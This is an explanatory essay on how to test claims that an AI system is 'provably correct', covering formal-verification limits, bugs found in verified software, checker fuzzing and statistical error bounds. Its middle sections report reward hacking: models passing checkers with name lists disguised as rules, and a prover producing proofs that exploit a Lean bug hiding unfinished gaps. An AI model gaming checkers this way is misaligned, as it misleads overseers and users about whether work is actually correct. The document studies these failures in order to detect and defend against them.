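EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, at 239 points where a test calls a library, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB. The proofs don't establish that the libraries' output is correct, so a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy them. They also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and they cover only programs that run as a single thread and include all their library code. Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of errors and that each guarantee is limited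 to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

Google DeepMind proved a stronger property for a single program, the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how Gemini agents and people verified the code together in a system called AlphaProof Code. They proved that the compiled program for Arm processors does what its specification requires. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million about the individual machine instructions.

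Agents also defined how the processor's instructions, registers and memory behave, and they drafted the specifications with the team. These definitions and specifications belong to the trusted base, unlike the proofs. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that refers to the Lean code, the reviewers had around 65,000 lines to read, far more than the single statement that mattered for the Riemann Hypothesis.

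These projects show how long a certificate a model can now write, but they do not measure coverage. Measuring it would require choosing the theorems or libraries to attempt before knowing which would work.

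## How a claim of provable correctness would be tested

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions about building access and advertises it as "provably correct". The company trained the model with a solver's verdicts as rewards, and the assistant shows a derivation with each answer. A customer can test the claim in five steps: write out the theorem with its quantifiers, list its premises, check each premise against the deployed system, list the trusted base, and then look for cases where the claim fails.

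### From a slogan to a theorem

The customer should first ask the company which theorem it has proved. If the company cites a reward under which only valid reasoning is optimal, it has a training guarantee, which does not cover the individual answers the customer sees. If it instead claims an answer guarantee, it is claiming that for every released answer $y$ to a question $x$, the checker accepted a list of steps, and that $y$ follows from the company's access rules if five premises hold. The customer can check each premise.

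| Premise | Check on the deployed system |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid steps | Submit invalid ones, and find out whether a timeout or an "unknown" counts as a pass |
| Every answer goes through the checker | Switch off the solver and ask a question; no answer should appear |
| The last formula matches the displayed answer | Compare the two for a sample of answers |
| The formulas mean what the sentences mean | Have a person read a sample without seeing the verdicts |
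| The access rules are consistent and up to date | Ask the solver whether all of them can be true together, and compare them with the door system |

The second check would expose a fallback like VeriLogic's, which releases the model's own prediction when no proof succeeds.

The trusted base includes the solver, the code that builds the formulas and reads the verdicts, the translation, the rules, and the page that displays the answer. Versions and settings matter too, because a company may have tested one release and deployed another.

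### Where verified software has failed

Two studies of ordinary verified software suggest where to look for faults. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, alongside ten other compilers or families of compiler tools. Their program Csmith writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the test doesn't require knowing the correct output in advance.

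"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, including CompCert, which is partly proved correct. CompCert compiled one short function to return 0 instead of 1. That bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. The formal description of the PowerPC processor also omitted the size limit of a 16-bit field, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions, which the assembler then rejected.

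CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no case where the version under development produced wrong code. Csmith also found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which transform the program, although it found bugs in those stages of all the other compilers. This is strong evidence that the proof worked where it applied. But Csmith did not generate strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the result doesn't extend to programs that use them.

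Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols that coordinate the servers and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
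| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make the verifier accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true at that point |

One of the 11 bugs was in code generated from a verified function, which ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not rule this out because it did not consider memory use. The components with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. In the access assistant, the corresponding lines build the formulas, call the solver and interpret its output, so the customer should start with those.

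Fonseca and colleagues also tested specifications by damaging the programs. In one system, they changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the server from executing the same request twice. The verifier still accepted the program, so the specification didn't require this protection. The developers replied that they had known this and that their definition of correctness did not include the protection. The customer can test the specification for the door to Alex's office in the same way, by replacing the program that controls the door with one that opens it for everybody. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the door to keep anyone out.

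### What would refute each guarantee

The four guarantees fail in different ways, and some embarrassing observations refute none of them.

| Claim | Refuted by | Not refuted by |
|---|---|---|
| Training guarantee | An optimal policy that errs more often than the theorem allows | A trained model that errs |
| Model guarantee | One question in the stated set on which the model breaks the limit | Errors on questions outside the set |
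| Statistical guarantee | Too many errors in a fresh sample from the same distribution | A single error |
| Answer guarantee | One released answer that has no certificate or is wrong under the specification | Any number of refusals |

If a training run misses the optimum, the theorem about the optimum is still true but does not apply to the trained model. Without a KL penalty, one training question can be enough to show that the run missed the optimum, if the model sometimes earns less reward on it than a derivation someone else has written.

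If the company's statistical guarantee is an error rate of at most 0.1%, a test on 1,000 fresh questions should produce no more than one error on average. Ten or more errors would occur only about once in ten million such tests if the claim were true.

When a certified answer is wrong, testers need to find out why. If the rule that engineers have access is out of date, the assistant's "yes" for Alex still follows from the stated rules, so the theorem holds. But the advertised claim is false unless it made clear that correctness was relative to those rules.

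### Requests for false proofs and altered premises

The most direct attack on an answer guarantee is to request proofs of false statements and allow many attempts. Any accepted proof reveals a fault in the trusted base. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. The researchers gave a translation model the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's Lean version declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable from an impossible hypothesis.

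All the translation models trained specifically for this task made errors of this kind, and the ones that translated correct statements best made the most. A test that used only true statements would therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order. A tester can often catch these errors by using a solver to check whether the hypotheses of each accepted proof can all be true together.

Changing the premises is a less demanding test. A program can generate thousands of altered questions without a human-written answer key, because the right answer to each is known in advance.

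| Change to the question about Alex | Right response |
|---|---|
| Remove "Every manager has access" | Yes |
| Remove "Alex is an engineer" | Uncertain |
| Replace "Every engineer has access" with "No engineer has access" | No |
| Add "Alex does not have access" | Report that the premises conflict |

A system that answers "yes" to all four questions may have learned what such questions usually look like. If it also has a certificate for each "yes", the checker or the translation is faulty.

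### Renamed problems

A correct derivation should still work when the names in the question change. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a test that doesn't need a second answer from the model. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A checker that tests only the labels also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name.

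The researchers renamed the trains and cars, left properties such as colour unchanged, and ran the same output through the checker again. A real rule still gives the right labels after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

GPT-5 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, took no shortcuts on the 250 easiest problems but took 184 on the 250 hardest. It found a real rule for only 3% of the hardest problems, but the label checker would have marked about 77% as solved. The number of shortcuts GPT-5 Mini took on 1,000 problems rose from none to 32 to more than 80 as it was allowed to reason for longer. Some shortcuts were disguised, as when GPT-5 wrote a statement in the form of a general rule whose conditions were a list of individual cars.

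Eight models that had not been trained with rewards from automatic checkers took no shortcuts, although Helff and colleagues had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models. Two openly documented models allow a cleaner comparison. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which received more training with such rewards, took 13.

The test covers one kind of puzzle and detects only whether a rule depends on names. A rule that listed all the properties of every eastbound train would still pass after the renaming, although it would generalize no better than a list of names.

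### Probing a checker before training

A developer can look for a checker's false acceptances before a model learns to exploit them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote careless and strict versions of three kinds of checker and gave both versions the same wrong responses. The careless mathematics checker, which took the first number anywhere in a response as the answer, accepted 83% of the wrong responses. The careless checker for program code accepted 56%, including programs that only printed the expected output. The strict versions accepted none.

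A simple random search that saw only the rewards found a wrong answer that the careless mathematics checker accepted within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. Ray deliberately built flaws into these checkers and did not train a language model on them, so these rates do not apply to real systems. He also tested an existing tool, the widely used checker math-verify. It accepted 10 of 60 responses that he counted as wrong, and all ten contained the right value but did not present it as a final answer in the required form.

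Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but only because it could not read any of them. A report that counts false acceptances should therefore also give the share of inputs the checker could process and the share of correct responses it accepted.

For a solver that checks reasoning steps, the awkward inputs should include:

- a formula that reverses the implication in its sentence
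- a step that cites itself or a later step
- premises that contradict each other
- a formula with a syntax error, which LogicReward would score by the model's confidence
- a formula so hard that the solver times out

Probing finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more, which a test with small numbers would never reveal. They also report that the share of wrong responses one checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. A developer should therefore repeat the probes during training, using responses from the current model.

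### Auditing the proofs that passed

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry". Lean normally warns about the gap and records that the theorem depends on sorryAx, an axiom that can prove anything. Versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that could suppress the warning. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was producing proofs that benefited from this bug.

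The researchers tested the model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. They used two methods: having the model write independent proofs, and running a search procedure that used the results of Lean's checks to decide which proof plans to pursue. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed any proof that depended on sorryAx, the axiom Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof.

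| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

When the proofs were independent, quadrupling the number of attempts added five apparent solutions but only one real solution. In the largest search, 19 of the 44 apparent solutions were false. The same audit found no false proofs from two other models or on three other benchmarks.

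Bodla and Yang ran the audit in the same Lean installation and note that it isn't an independent validation. A second proof checker would catch a proof that exploits a bug in the first kernel. It might not reject a proof that uses sorryAx, because a kernel checks whether a proof follows from the declared axioms, and Lean declares sorryAx as an axiom. A tester therefore needs both the audit and a second checker.

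*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) also recommends that testers use patched versions of Lean, forbid extra axioms, and restrict native_decide, a command that adds Lean's whole compiler to the code that must be trusted. The Lean community's tool "comparator" enforces rules of this kind.

### Reading the formal statements

An audited proof can still prove the wrong statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for faulty statements on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks. These versions contain about 10,000 problems in total, counting copies of the same problem separately. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other.

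One release of a single benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398, and 199 warnings there concern axioms or unfinished proofs. Most of the remaining warnings are about hazards that may be harmless. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement $(a - b) + b = a$ looks true, but it is therefore false for $a = 2$ and $b = 3$.

Some errors came from the original problem. One ProverBench item states that all integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, where $u = y - 2x$. But the solution $x = 0$, $y = 1$ gives $u = 1$, so the left side is $\sqrt{3}$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt{3}$. The source had swapped $x$ and $u$. The Lean version also left out the definition of $u$.

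Defects in formal statements can raise or lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had been proven faulty. Two proving models that had solved none of the faulty versions solved three and two of the corrected ones. Other statements were easier than the problems they were meant to express, and models scored lower after people repaired them. In one case outside the benchmarks, the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős using a formal version weaker than he had intended, a discrepancy nobody had noticed until then.

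Language models can help with the review, but people still have to read the statements. On 92 problems chosen for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Reading the statements is feasible for one theorem, but the access assistant may translate 10,000 questions a day, which would take over 800 hours to read at five minutes each.

Reviewers would read a random sample of the accepted answers. If they find no mistranslation in 300 answers, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the mistranslation rate is at most about 1%. The company's guarantee about its answers then depends on a statistical guarantee about the translations.

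### How much a clean test shows

The 1% figure follows from a general rule. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a system fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A test with no failures therefore gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.1% for 3,000 trials, and a limit of one in a million requires 3 million. If people need one minute to judge each answer, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

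The trials must be independent. Suppose a tester generates 3,000 questions from 30 templates, and the model either always succeeds or always fails on a template. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%. The tester also needs new questions after each round of fixes, because once a developer has fixed the failures on a test set, the model will pass it the next time.

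The rule also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. A test that finds no errors can still miss a rare kind of question, as with the model that failed only on people called Bartholomew. If the assistant is always wrong about contractors and the customer hires many of them after the test, the reported limit no longer applies.

Hostile users deliberately break the assumption. If one phrasing in 100,000 leads to a wrong answer, a random test of 3,000 phrasings will miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it once can use it in every question. Automated attacks can help the tester find such phrasings first, but when they fail, a better attack might still succeed. A sound checker avoids this problem because it never accepts an invalid proof.

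### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee about sets of answers. For the access assistant, a tester takes 99 questions with known answers and scores each one as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the system responds to a new question by listing every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. For example, if the model assigns 0.6 to "yes", 0.35 to "uncertain" and 0.05 to "no", the user sees "yes or uncertain".

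At least 90% of such lists contain the right answer, whatever the quality of the model. This is because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which fails if contractors become more common after the calibration or if an attacker chooses the question.

The 90% figure is an average over questions, so the lists could contain the right answer for nearly all employees but for no contractors. A poor model also produces long lists. The list "yes, no or uncertain" always contains the right answer, but it does not help a guard decide whether to let Alex in.
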